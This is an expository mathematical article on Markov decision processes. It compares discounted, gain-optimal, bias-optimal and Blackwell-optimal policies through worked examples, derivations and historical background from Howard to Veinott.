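# Discounted, gain-optimal and bias-optimal policies in Markov decision processes

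## Decisions without an end date and three ways to score them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a situation that changes partly because of those decisions and partly by chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and telecommunications engineers now use it, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to act from the rewards it receives. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state, whose probability depends on the action.

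Many such problems have no natural last step. A retailer, for example, decides every season which customers should get a catalogue and expects to do so indefinitely. The sum of all future rewards is then usually infinite for good and mediocre plans alike, so it is a poor way to compare them. The theory uses three scores instead: the discounted total reward, which shrinks rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay; the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step; and the bias, which is the total reward gained or lost, relative to that average, on the way to it. The scores can favour different plans. A series of finer criteria, ending with one named after the statistician David Blackwell, breaks ties that remain after gain and bias.

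### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. At steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, the decision-maker observes the state s and chooses an action a. The action yields a reward with expected value r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The expected reward and the transition probability depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions (the Markov property).

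A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history and on chance. A stationary deterministic policy fixes one action for each state and uses it at all times. With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ such policies, a finite but often enormous number. We can ignore all other policies because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal under each of the discounted, average and Blackwell criteria. The word "policy" on its own therefore means a stationary deterministic policy.

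Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the state follows a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the chain's transition matrix P, the entry in row s and column s′ is p(s′ | s, a), where a is the policy's action in s. The entry in the same position in the t-th power of P is the probability of getting from s to s′ in exactly t steps.

A state is recurrent under a policy if the process, started there, returns with probability 1, in which case it returns infinitely often. A state is transient if the process has some chance of never returning, and the expected number of visits is then finite. A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states that can all reach one another and that the process never leaves. Every finite chain has at least one (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement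 learning*). The process may pass through transient states first, but it eventually enters a recurrent class and stays there. These classifications depend on the policy, so changing the action in one state can make other states transient that were recurrent.

### Four choices from one state

A model with four states, A, B, C and D, is enough to make the criteria disagree. Only A offers a choice. In B the decision-maker earns 1 at every step and stays in B. In C the reward is 0 at every step, again for ever. D yields 4 once and leads to B. The actions in A are:

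- quick, which earns 10 and leads to C
- slow, which earns 0 and leads to B
- late, which earns 0 and leads to D
- early, which earns 3 and leads to B

The model is deterministic and has exactly four policies, one for each action in A. Under every policy, states A and D are transient, and B and C are each a separate recurrent class.

Starting from A, quick earns a total reward of 10, and the other three earn infinite totals. The total therefore cannot distinguish early from slow, although early is 3 ahead after one step and stays 3 ahead forever. Dewanto and Gallagher treat an infinite limit as nonexistent, which rules out comparing two infinite totals. The total can also stay bounded but fail to converge. In a loop of two states that yield 1 and −1 in turn, the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

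Total reward works in some models, such as those where every policy is certain to reach a terminal state with no further rewards. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes a somewhat wider family, the stochastic shortest path problems, for which the theory of total reward is well established. In other models, the decision-maker needs another score.

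### Discounted value, gain and bias

Fix a policy and a starting state s, and write R₀, R₁, R₂, … for the rewards that follow and E for an expected value. For a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the discounted value is

v(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The discounted value of a policy is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ < 1 for every step of delay. If no reward is larger than M in size, the sum is at most M/(1−γ) in size, so it is finite.

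The discount factor γ has two common interpretations. It can represent an interest rate of ρ = (1−γ)/γ per step, which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. It can also represent the risk that the process stops. Dewanto and Gallagher recall the standard result that the discounted value equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that ends with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever the decision-maker does. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent per step, or to an average lifetime of ten steps.

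The gain is

g(s) = lim E[R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₜ₋₁] / t, as t → ∞

The gain is the average reward per step in the long run. In a finite model the limit exists for every policy and every starting state. Rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect it, so quick has a gain of 0 even though it earns 10 at the start.

The bias is

h(s) = lim (E[R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₜ₋₁] − t·g(s)), as t → ∞

A policy's bias from a state is the sum, over all future steps, of the reward minus the gain. Early has a gain of 1 and earns 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on from A. Its reward exceeds the gain by 2 at the first step and equals it afterwards, so its bias from A is 2.

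The limit in the definition of the bias may not exist, because the bracketed quantity can oscillate forever in a chain that cycles. The usual remedy is a Cesàro limit, which is the limit of the running average of the successive sums. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) builds this into its definition. In the loop that yields 1 and −1 in turn, the gain is 0. Starting from the state with reward 1, the sums are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and their running average converges to 1/2, so the bias of that state is 1/2. The bias of the other state is −1/2.

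Comparing biases makes sense only between policies with the same gain. From A, quick has a bias of 10 and early has a bias of 2, yet from the ninth step onwards early has earned more in total, and its lead grows without limit.

### The discounted optimality equation

Write V(s) for the largest discounted value that any policy achieves from state s. These numbers satisfy the discounted optimality equation, one line for each state:

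V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }, with the sum running over all next states s′

The optimal value of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected discounted optimal value of the next state. According to QuantEcon's open lectures on computational economics, the optimal value function is the only solution to this equation, and a policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state attains the maximum. A single such policy is optimal from every starting state.

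The solution is unique because discounting shrinks the difference between any two guesses. Let T map any list u of guessed values, one for each state, to the right-hand side of the equation with u in place of V. Suppose two lists u and w differ by at most d in any state.

1. For a fixed action, the two weighted averages of next-state values differ by at most d, since an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. After the multiplication by γ they differ by at most γd.
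2. The rewards are the same on both sides, so the quantities inside the maximum differ by at most γd for every action, and hence so do the maxima.
3. T therefore brings any two lists closer by a factor of γ or better. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.
4. If u and w both solve the equation, T leaves both as they are. Their largest difference d then satisfies d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0 because γ is less than 1.

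A solution exists for the same reason. If we apply T repeatedly, starting from any list, each change is at most γ times as large as the one before, so the lists converge to a solution of the equation. This method of computing the solution is called value iteration.

In the four-state model, the equation gives V(C) = 0 and V(B) = 1 + γV(B), so V(B) = 1/(1−γ). It also gives V(D) = 4 + γ/(1−γ). The value of A is the largest of four numbers: 10 for quick, γ/(1−γ) for slow, 4γ + γ²/(1−γ) for late and 3 + γ/(1−γ) for early.

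With γ = 1 the argument fails, and the equation no longer determines V. The line for B becomes V(B) = 1 + V(B), which has no solution, and the line for C becomes V(C) = V(C), which is true for every number. Gain and bias therefore need their own equations.

### Where the criteria part

| Action in A | Rewards | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 10, 0, 0, 0, … | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
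| slow | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 4 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| late | 0, 4, 1, 1, … | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1 | 2 |
| early | 3, 1, 1, 1, … | 7 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Under discounting, quick is the best policy for every γ below 7/8, and early is the best for every γ above it. At γ = 7/8 the interest rate is 1/7, so an income of 1 per step, starting at the next step, is worth 7. Early also earns 3 immediately, for a total of 10, which equals the value of quick.

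Under discounting, early is always worth more than late. Both earn 4 over the first two steps, but early earns 3 of the 4 one step sooner. Its advantage is 3(1−γ), which shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

The policies slow, late and early are all gain-optimal, with an average of 1 a step. Bias breaks ties among gain-optimal policies, and it rules out slow, whose total earnings stay 3 behind those of the other two. Late and early have the same bias because their total earnings are equal from the second step on.

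A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is discount-optimal for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Only early meets this condition, and it is discount-optimal from 7/8 upwards. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines the Blackwell threshold as the smallest discount factor beyond which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. Here it is 7/8. A decision-maker who solves the discounted problem with γ = 0.8 to find the best long-run policy gets quick, the only one of the four policies with a gain of 0.

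### Classes of model

Quick permanently lowers the average because no action leads out of C. Whether a bad choice can be undone depends on which states can reach which others, and researchers classify models on this basis. Small examples with states X, Y and Z show the main classes.

- Recurrent: under every policy, all the states together form one recurrent class. Example: every action in X leads to Y and every action in Y leads to X, though the actions may earn different rewards.
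- Unichain: every policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states besides. Example: every action in X leads to Y, and every action in Y stays there. X is transient.
- Communicating: for any two states, some policy can lead from one to the other. Example: X and Y each offer a choice between staying and moving to the other.
- Weakly communicating: the model consists of one closed set of states that communicate in this way, plus possibly some states that are transient under every policy. Example: the stay-or-move pair with a third state Z, from which every action leads to X and to which no action leads back.
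- Multichain: some policy has two or more recurrent classes. Example: from X one action leads to Y and another to Z, and the process never leaves either.

These classes of model overlap. The stay-or-move pair is communicating, but it is also multichain, because the policy that stays in both states has two recurrent classes. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that in a weakly communicating model, all randomised policies that give every action some probability share the same single recurrent class. A policy that rules out some actions may have several. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a unichain model is always weakly communicating, so a model that is not weakly communicating is always multichain.

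Many authors use "multichain" for a general model with no restrictions. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), on models with added constraints, uses the word this way when it treats unichain models as a subset of weakly communicating models, and those as a subset of multichain models. In the strict sense above, however, a unichain model is never multichain.

The classification matters most for the gain. In a weakly communicating model, the optimal gain is the same from every starting state. Yu and Heidt explain this intuitively by saying that mistakes can always be undone. Apart from states that are transient under every policy, the decision-maker can get from any state to the part of the model with the highest average reward, and the reward lost on the way doesn't affect the long-run average. Suppose that staying in X earns 1 a step, and that staying in Y or moving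 earns 0. The policy that always stays has a gain of 1 from X and 0 from Y, but the optimal gain is 1 from both because a better policy moves from Y to X.

Without that freedom the optimal gain may depend on the starting state, as it does in the four-state model, where it is 1 from A, B and D and 0 from C. Yu and Heidt give the example of a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again, or takes a risky route and damages its components beyond repair. They think essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions falls into this class. Much of the work on learning policies from data avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025), for example, covers only communicating models.

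We can test whether a model is communicating by drawing an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action in s gives s′ a positive probability, then checking that the arrows lead from every state to every other. The unichain property is harder to verify, since it concerns every policy and there are exponentially many of them. Grand-Clément and Petrik cite a 2007 proof by John Tsitsiklis that checking it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify.

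### Origins

The subject grew out of work on catalogue mailing for the American retailer Sears, Roebuck by Ronald Howard, who wrote the doctoral thesis *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard 2002), a reprinted recollection from 1978, describes a model with about 50 states and one transition each season. The reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer found the best policy under both the discounted and the average criterion. The new policy gave up some immediate return for better future states, and was predicted to raise profit by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year.

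Howard came away suspecting that he could find the best policy directly, and after about six months of work he developed policy iteration, which evaluates a policy exactly, improves it and repeats. The method appeared in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Because the Sears work was confidential, the book used artificial examples. In one, a taxicab driver works three towns and chooses in each whether to cruise, queue at a cab stand or, except in one town, wait for a radio call. A University of Texas teaching page reproduces this example.

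Blackwell's *Discrete dynamic programming* followed in 1962. Its abstract, reprinted by the online archive Celebratio, credits Howard with solving the discounted problem and calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated a discount factor of 1 as the limit of factors below 1. According to Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* (1974), Blackwell called a policy optimal if it is discount-optimal for all factors sufficiently near 1, and proved that a stationary policy of this kind exists, but gave no way to construct it. Blackwell's paper also introduced "nearly optimal" policies, whose shortfall in discounted value against an optimal policy tends to 0 as the factor tends to 1. In the four-state model, late is nearly optimal and early is optimal. Blackwell's "optimal" policies are now called Blackwell-optimal, and his "nearly optimal"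 policies are now called bias-optimal.

Blackwell could compute nearly optimal policies only in special cases. According to Sladký, the operations researcher Arthur Veinott gave the general algorithm in *On Finding Optimal Policies in Discrete Dynamic Programming with No Discounting* (1966). Veinott also proposed a criterion that avoids discounting, based on the Cesàro mean of the expected returns over longer and longer finite horizons, and conjectured that some stationary policy is always optimal under it. Denardo and Miller proved the conjecture in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968).

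In 1969 Veinott ordered the criteria in a sequence, n-discount optimality for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy is n-discount-optimal if no other policy's advantage in value, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, remains positive in the limit as γ goes to 1. Gain optimality is the case n = −1 and bias optimality the case n = 0. Increasing n can only rule out policies, and Veinott showed that when n equals the number of states, the remaining policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. In the four-state model, n = 1 is enough. The value of late is 3(1−γ) below that of early, so dividing by (1−γ) leaves a constant gap of 3, which rules out late.

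## Computing the gain and bias of a given policy

Veinott's sequence of criteria starts with the gain and the bias. For any one policy, both come from linear algebra. Let P be the policy's transition matrix, r the column of its expected rewards, with one entry for each state, and I the identity matrix. The computation has four steps:

1. Find the recurrent classes of P.
2. Form the limiting matrix P*, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the long-run share of steps that the process spends in s′ after starting from s.
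3. Multiply to get the gain, g = P*r.
4. Form the deviation matrix H = (I − P + P*)⁻¹ − P* and multiply again to get the bias, h = Hr.

### The limiting matrix and the gain

To find the recurrent classes, we draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever P(s, s′) > 0 and group the states that can reach one another along the arrows. A group that no arrow leaves is a recurrent class. All other states are transient.

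The formal definition of P* is a Cesàro limit, which exists for every finite chain:

P* = lim (I + P + P² + … + Pᵗ⁻¹) / t, as t → ∞

The classes give P* directly, so there is no need to compute powers of P. The columns of transient states are 0. The rows of states in the same recurrent class all equal the class's stationary distribution μ, which is the probability distribution on the class that satisfies μP = μ. The row of a transient state is an average of these stationary distributions, weighted by the probabilities of ending up in each class. These probabilities also solve linear equations, because the probability of ending up in a class from a transient state s is the average of that probability over the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

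The lecture slides *Optimality Conditions & Classification of Average Cost MDPs* include a policy with two states, X and Y. From X, the process stays with probability 0.8 and moves to Y with probability 0.2. From Y, it stays with probability 0.6 and moves to X with probability 0.4. The slides assign a cost of 1 to X and 2 to Y, treated here as rewards. The two states form one recurrent class, so both rows of P* equal the stationary distribution μ. In the long run, moves from X to Y are as frequent as moves from Y to X, so 0.2μ(X) = 0.4μ(Y) and μ = (2/3, 1/3). The gain from either state is 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 4/3.

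Under the policy early, the process in the four-state model reaches B or C within one step and stays there, so P* = P. With the states in the order A, B, C, D, the rewards are (3, 1, 0, 4) and the gain is (1, 1, 0, 1). If A had another action that led to B or C with probability 1/2 each, the gain from A under that action would be 1/2, although in any one run the process would earn a long-run average of either 1 or 0 per step.

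### The deviation matrix and the bias

Adding a step at the start or the end does not change long-run shares, so PP* = P*P = P*P* = P*. These identities imply that I − P + P* is invertible. Suppose (I − P + P*)x = 0 for some column vector x. Multiplying by P* gives P*x = 0, which leaves x = Px. Then x = Pᵗx for every t, and averaging over t gives x = P*x = 0. Since I − P + P* is square and sends only the zero vector to zero, it has an inverse.

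If the chain does not cycle, the deviation matrix is also an infinite sum:

H = (I − P*) + (P − P*) + (P² − P*) + …

The entry of H in row s and column s′ is therefore the number of extra visits to s′ that the process makes when it starts from s, compared with visiting s′ at its long-run rate from the outset. Multiplying the extra visits by the rewards gives the bias. In the two-state example,

- the row of H for X is (5/9, −5/9), so h(X) = 5/9 · 1 − 5/9 · 2 = −5/9
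- the row of H for Y is (−10/9, 10/9), so h(Y) = −10/9 · 1 + 10/9 · 2 = 10/9

The bias of Y is 5/3 higher than the bias of X. Ortner (2024) explains in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* that the difference between the biases of two states is the advantage in accumulated reward of starting from one rather than the other. Starting from Y therefore gives 5/3 more accumulated reward than starting from X, although the long-run average is the same.

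Names and formulas vary between sources. Nazarathy (2014), in *Advanced Finite Regular Markov Chains*, calls (I − P + P*)⁻¹ the fundamental matrix and H the deviation matrix, while the lecture slides call H the fundamental matrix. Yu and Heidt write the bias as (I − P + P*)⁻¹(r − g), which equals Hr because (I − P + P*)⁻¹P* = P*.

### The Poisson equation

The definition of H gives (I − P + P*)H = I − P*. Multiplying by P* from the left turns this into P*H = 0, so one term drops out and (I − P)H = I − P* remains. Applying both results to r gives

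g + h = r + Ph, with P*h = 0

In the Poisson equation, each state's gain plus its bias equals the immediate reward plus the expected bias of the next state. Together with P*h = 0, this equation determines the bias h completely, because adding the two gives (I − P + P*)h = r − g, and the matrix on the left is invertible. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same normalisation and calls the result the canonical bias.

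Without the condition P*h = 0, the Poisson equation has infinitely many solutions. *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes* (Cao and Zhang, 2005) calls any solution a potential, and another common name is a relative value function. If h is a solution and u is any column vector with Pu = u, then h + u is also a solution. Such a u is constant on each recurrent class, and its value at a transient state is the average of those constants, weighted by the probabilities of ending up in each class. The solutions therefore have one free constant per recurrent class. Under the policy early, the bias is (2, 0, 0, 3), and the solutions are (2 + c, c, d, 3 + c) for any numbers c and d.

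Nazarathy's notes state that every solution of the Poisson equation satisfies P*h = 0 and also that solutions can differ by a constant. These claims contradict each other, because adding a constant c to every entry of h adds c to every entry of P*h.

For larger models, solving linear equations usually takes less computation than forming P* and H. The equations are g = Pg and g + h = r + Ph. The first equation is necessary when there are several recurrent classes, because any h satisfies the second with a suitable g. With a single recurrent class, we can set the relative value of one state to 0, solve the second equation for the gain and the other relative values, and subtract the average of the relative values under μ from each of them. In the two-state example, setting the relative value of X to 0 gives Y a relative value of 5/3. The average is 1/3 · 5/3 = 5/9, and subtracting it again gives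 biases of −5/9 for X and 10/9 for Y.

A third set of equations does not involve P*. Cao and Zhang show that the bias satisfies h + w = Pw for some column vector w. Conversely, if h satisfies this equation for some w, multiplying by P* gives P*h = 0. Under the policy early, the equation for B is h(B) + w(B) = w(B), so h(B) = 0.

For policies with one recurrent class, Ortner gives a relative value function w(s) = −Σ μ(s′) r(s′) τ(s, s′), where the sum runs over all states s′ other than s, and τ(s, s′) is the expected number of steps until the process first reaches s′ from s. In the two-state example, the process needs 5 steps on average to get from X to Y and 2.5 to get back, so w(X) = −10/3 and w(Y) = −5/3, which are again 5/3 apart. States that take many steps to reach from one another can therefore have very different biases.

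### From discounted value to gain and bias

The Poisson equation also connects the bias to the discounted value v. Start with the expected total reward over the first T steps, which is (I + P + … + Pᵀ⁻¹)r. Replace r by g + h − Ph. Each term −Pᵗ⁺¹h cancels against the next +Pᵗ⁺¹h, and since Pg = g,

total over T steps = Tg + h − Pᵀh

The same substitution in v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … gives

v = g/(1−γ) + h − (1−γ)(Ph + γP²h + γ²P³h + …)

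The weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the expected biases at future steps. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over more and more steps, and the average approaches the long-run average P*h, which is 0. Hence

v = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ goes to 1

This is the truncated Laurent expansion, a power series that includes a negative power. Dewanto and Gallagher trace it to Blackwell's 1962 paper. It shows that when γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher gain has the higher discounted value, and that if two policies have equal gain, the one with the higher bias does. Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ shows that (1−γ)v tends to the gain as γ tends to 1. With a relative value function w in place of h, the weighted average would tend to P*w, and the constant term would be w − P*w, which is the bias.

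The exact formula also limits the error at any fixed γ. A weighted average of biases lies between the smallest and the largest entry of h, so it cannot differ from h(s) by more than the span of h. For every state s and every γ,

|v(s) − g(s)/(1−γ)| ≤ span(h)

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves this by showing that the total over T steps is within span(h) of Tg, then dividing by T. The proof uses only the Poisson equation, so h can be any relative value function. Ortner recalls that, for a policy with one recurrent class and rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the longest expected travel time between two states.

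Veinott's algorithm for his sequence of criteria relies on the full series. Since γ = 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the interest rate, I − γP equals (ρI + I − P)/(1+ρ). For small ρ the inverse of ρI + I − P is

P*/ρ + H − ρH² + ρ²H³ − …

To check this, multiply the series by ρI + I − P. The factor ρI turns the series into P* + ρH − ρ²H² + …. The factor I − P removes the first term, because (I − P)P* = 0, and lowers each power of H by one, which leaves (I − P*) − ρH + ρ²H² − …. The two results add up to I. Applying the inverse to r and multiplying by 1+ρ gives

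v = (1+ρ)(g/ρ + h − ρHh + ρ²H²h − …)

According to Nazarathy, the series converges when ρ is smaller than the absolute value of every nonzero eigenvalue of I − P. The first term is the gain divided by 1−γ, since (1+ρ)/ρ = 1/(1−γ). Allamigeon and colleagues also discount the first reward, so their series lacks the factor 1+ρ.

Cao and Zhang call −Hh the second-order bias. They show that it is the negative of a weighted sum, over all steps, of the expected reward minus the gain, with weight 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on. It is therefore lower when the same surplus arrives later. The finer criteria in Veinott's sequence compare policies by this term and the ones after it.

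### The four-state model

In the four-state model, the bias under every policy is 0 at B and C and 3 at D, because D earns 3 more than its gain a single time. The bias at A is already known to be 10 for quick, −1 for slow, and 2 for both late and early.

| Action in A | Discounted value from A | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| slow | 1/(1−γ) − 1 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
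| late | 1/(1−γ) + 2 − 3(1−γ) | 6.4 | 11.7 | 101.97 |
| early | 1/(1−γ) + 2 | 7 | 12 | 102 |

For quick, slow and early, gain and bias give the discounted value exactly at every γ, because the process is in B or C after one step and the bias there is 0. Late passes through D, where the bias is 3, so its weighted average of future biases is 3(1−γ), and its discounted value is lower than early's by exactly that amount. In the full series, the first term where the two policies differ is the ρ term, and early has the larger coefficient inside the brackets, −2 compared with −5 for late.

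The span bound is tight here. The bias of the policy quick is (10, 0, 0, 3), which has a span of 10. Starting from A, the gain is 0 and the discounted value is 10, so the error in approximating the discounted value by g/(1−γ) equals the span at every γ.

### Chains that cycle

The plain sum of each step's reward minus the gain converges only if Pᵀh tends to 0 as T grows. This condition can fail in a periodic chain, where returns to a state are possible only at multiples of some number of steps greater than 1. It fails, for example, in the loop that yields 1 and −1 in turn. Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients*, use a two-state loop with rewards of 0 and 2, which has a gain of 1 and biases of −1/2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second.

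A common mistake is to compute P* by raising P to a high power. In this two-state loop, every even power of P is I and every odd power swaps the states, so this method wrongly gives a gain of 0 or 2 from the first state. The true P* has 1/2 in every position. With that matrix, the formula h = Hr gives biases of −1/2 and 1/2, with no adjustment for periodicity. Discounting gives the same bias for the first state, where v = 2γ/(1−γ²). Subtracting 1/(1−γ) leaves −1/(1+γ), which tends to −1/2 as γ approaches 1.

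The bias of a periodic chain is also harder to interpret. Xu and Aggarwal consider a loop with an even number d of states, where the first half earn 1 and the second half earn 0. The largest bias is d/8, or 10 in a loop of 80 states. No state is transient, so the bias reflects only where in the cycle the process starts. They propose separating such lasting cycles from the reward lost in reaching them. Their decomposition contains the same information as gain and bias, and they describe both evaluations as correct.

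### Relative values are not biases

Many programs report relative values with some reference state set to 0. Differences between states under one policy are correct within a recurrent class, but comparing the values across policies can be misleading. Suppose A is the reference state in the four-state model. B has a relative value of −2 under early and 1 under slow, so slow looks better by 3 from B, although both policies earn exactly 1 per step from there. All policies have a value of 0 at A, so they look equally good there.

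Relative values can fail to show which of two policies has the larger bias, even when the reference state is recurrent under both. Suppose the decision-maker in X can either stay and earn 0, or earn 1 and move to Y, where the only action gives a reward of −1 and leads back to X. Both policies have a gain of 0, and with X as the reference state, both give Y a relative value of −1. But the policy that stays has a bias of 0 in X and −1 in Y, while the policy that loops has a bias of 1/2 in X and −1/2 in Y. The looping policy's bias is higher by 1/2 in both states because its cumulative reward, averaged over time, is 1/2 higher. The relative values omit this difference, which can be found only by imposing P*h = 0.

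Relative values can safely be used as biases when every policy ends up in the same absorbing state, a state that the process never leaves, and that state is the reference. P*h = 0 then means that the absorbing state has a bias of 0, the same as its relative value. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, give an example in which two actions lead to an absorbing state that earns 1 a step. One action earns 100 on the way and the other earns 1, so the bias of the starting state is 99 with the first action and 0 with the second. Setting the absorbing state's relative value to 0 gives the same numbers.

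## Finding a gain-optimal policy

Evaluating all mⁿ policies is feasible only in very small models. As with discounted value, optimality equations describe the best policy directly. Policy iteration, linear programming and relative value iteration are the standard ways to solve them.

### Two nested equations

Write g(s) for the highest gain that any policy achieves from state s. These numbers satisfy two equations, together with a list of numbers h(s). The gain equation is

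g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

and the bias equation is

g(s) + h(s) = max over a in G(s) of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

Here G(s) is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation. After any of these actions, the best long-run average reward available from the next state equals, in expectation, the best available from s. The bias equation is the Poisson equation with a maximum over G(s). The two equations are nested because the solution of the gain equation determines G(s).

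In the four-state model, the optimal gain is 0 from C and 1 from the other states. Quick is the only action in A that leads to C, so it is not in G(A). If we set h(B) = h(C) = 0, then h(D) = 3. In the bias equation at A, slow gives 0 and late and early each give 3. Quick would give 10, but it is excluded, so g(A) + h(A) = 3 and h(A) = 2.

Many authors simplify the bias equation by taking the maximum over all actions. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* warns that a solution of these modified equations can have the wrong gain. For example, suppose a model has two states, X and Y, all rewards are 0, Y is absorbing, and the decision-maker in X can stay or move to Y. The true gain is 0 in both states. But g = 1 and h = −1 in X, with g = h = 0 in Y, also satisfies the modified equations, because staying attains the maximum in the gain equation and moving attains it in the bias equation.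 A solution has the right gain if a single policy attains both maxima. Such a solution always exists, because we can add Mg to the bias h of a Blackwell-optimal policy for a large enough number M. In the four-state model, this raises the score of early to 3 + M and leaves quick at 10, so any M ≥ 7 works.

*Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2022) states that the modified equations determine the optimal gain uniquely, but the model with X and Y is a counterexample. The paper's description of gain-optimal policies, used below, still holds because it starts from the true optimal gain.

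### When one equation is enough

If the optimal gain is the same number g from every state, every action satisfies the gain equation and G(s) contains all actions. Only one equation is left:

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

This covers all weakly communicating models, including the unichain ones. Textbook methods often assume the unichain property, which is a poor condition to rely on because it is hard to check. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves this by turning a logical formula into a model. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three variables to have a certain truth value. The model has two special states, a and b, and for each variable a "true" state and a "false" state, from which the policy returns the process to a or to b. To keep a and b in separate recurrent classes, the policy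 must return one state of each pair to a and the other to b, which amounts to choosing a truth value. From a, the process also visits the clauses at random, and it can get back to a from a clause only through a truth value that satisfies the clause. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

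Checking whether a model is unichain is easy in some special cases. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives fast algorithms for models with a state that is recurrent under all policies or absorbing under some action. A deterministic model is unichain exactly when any two cycles in its graph share a state, a result that *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) takes from Feinberg and Yang. The four-state model is not unichain because the loops at B and C share no state.

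Tsitsiklis recommends checking instead whether the model is weakly communicating, which standard graph algorithms do in polynomial time. No simpler condition could do much better, because a model that is not weakly communicating has the same optimal gain from every state only if its rewards happen to make it so. This occurs, for example, when two separate parts of the model have equal best average rewards.

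### Why a solution gives the optimal gain

Let g and h solve the nested equations. Any policy with transition matrix P, limiting matrix P* and rewards r has gain P*r.

1. The gain equation implies Pg ≤ g in every state. Since P*P = P*, the product P*(Pg − g) is 0. P* gives every recurrent state positive weight, so Pg = g in all recurrent states, and the policy's actions there belong to G(s).
2. The bias equation therefore implies r + Ph ≤ g + h in the recurrent states. P* gives transient states no weight, so we can multiply by P* and obtain P*r ≤ P*g.
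3. Applying Pg ≤ g repeatedly gives Pᵗg ≤ g for every t, and averaging over t gives P*g ≤ g. Hence P*r ≤ g, so no policy has a gain above g.
4. If a policy attains the maximum in both equations in every state, then Pg = g and r + Ph = g + h. Multiplying the latter by P* gives P*r = P*g = g, so the policy is gain-optimal.

An identity from *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* shows how much a policy loses if it does not attain the maxima. With H for the policy's deviation matrix,

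P*r − g = H(Pg − g) + P*(r + Ph − g − h)

It holds for any lists g and h. Since H(I − P) = I − P*, the term with H equals P*g − g, and the term with P* equals P*r − P*g. When g is the optimal gain, the term with H measures what the policy loses by moving to states with a lower optimal gain, and the term with P* measures what it loses repeatedly in its recurrent states. Quick, for example, takes the process from a state with optimal gain 1 to one with optimal gain 0. The process visits A once, so the loss is 1. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, derive a similar split for randomised policies that give every action some probability.

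### Exactly which policies are gain-optimal

A policy that attains both maxima in every state is gain optimal, but a gain-optimal policy need not attain both. At A, the action slow scores 0 in the bias equation, where the maximum is 3, yet choosing it still gives a gain of 1, the highest possible. In the identity, the steering term is 0 because slow leads to B, which has the same optimal gain as A. The other term is 0 because P* gives no weight to transient states such as A.

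Gast and colleagues prove the exact condition. A policy is gain-optimal if and only if

- its actions preserve the optimal gain in every state, so that Pg = g, and
- its actions attain the maximum in the bias equation in every recurrent state of the policy.

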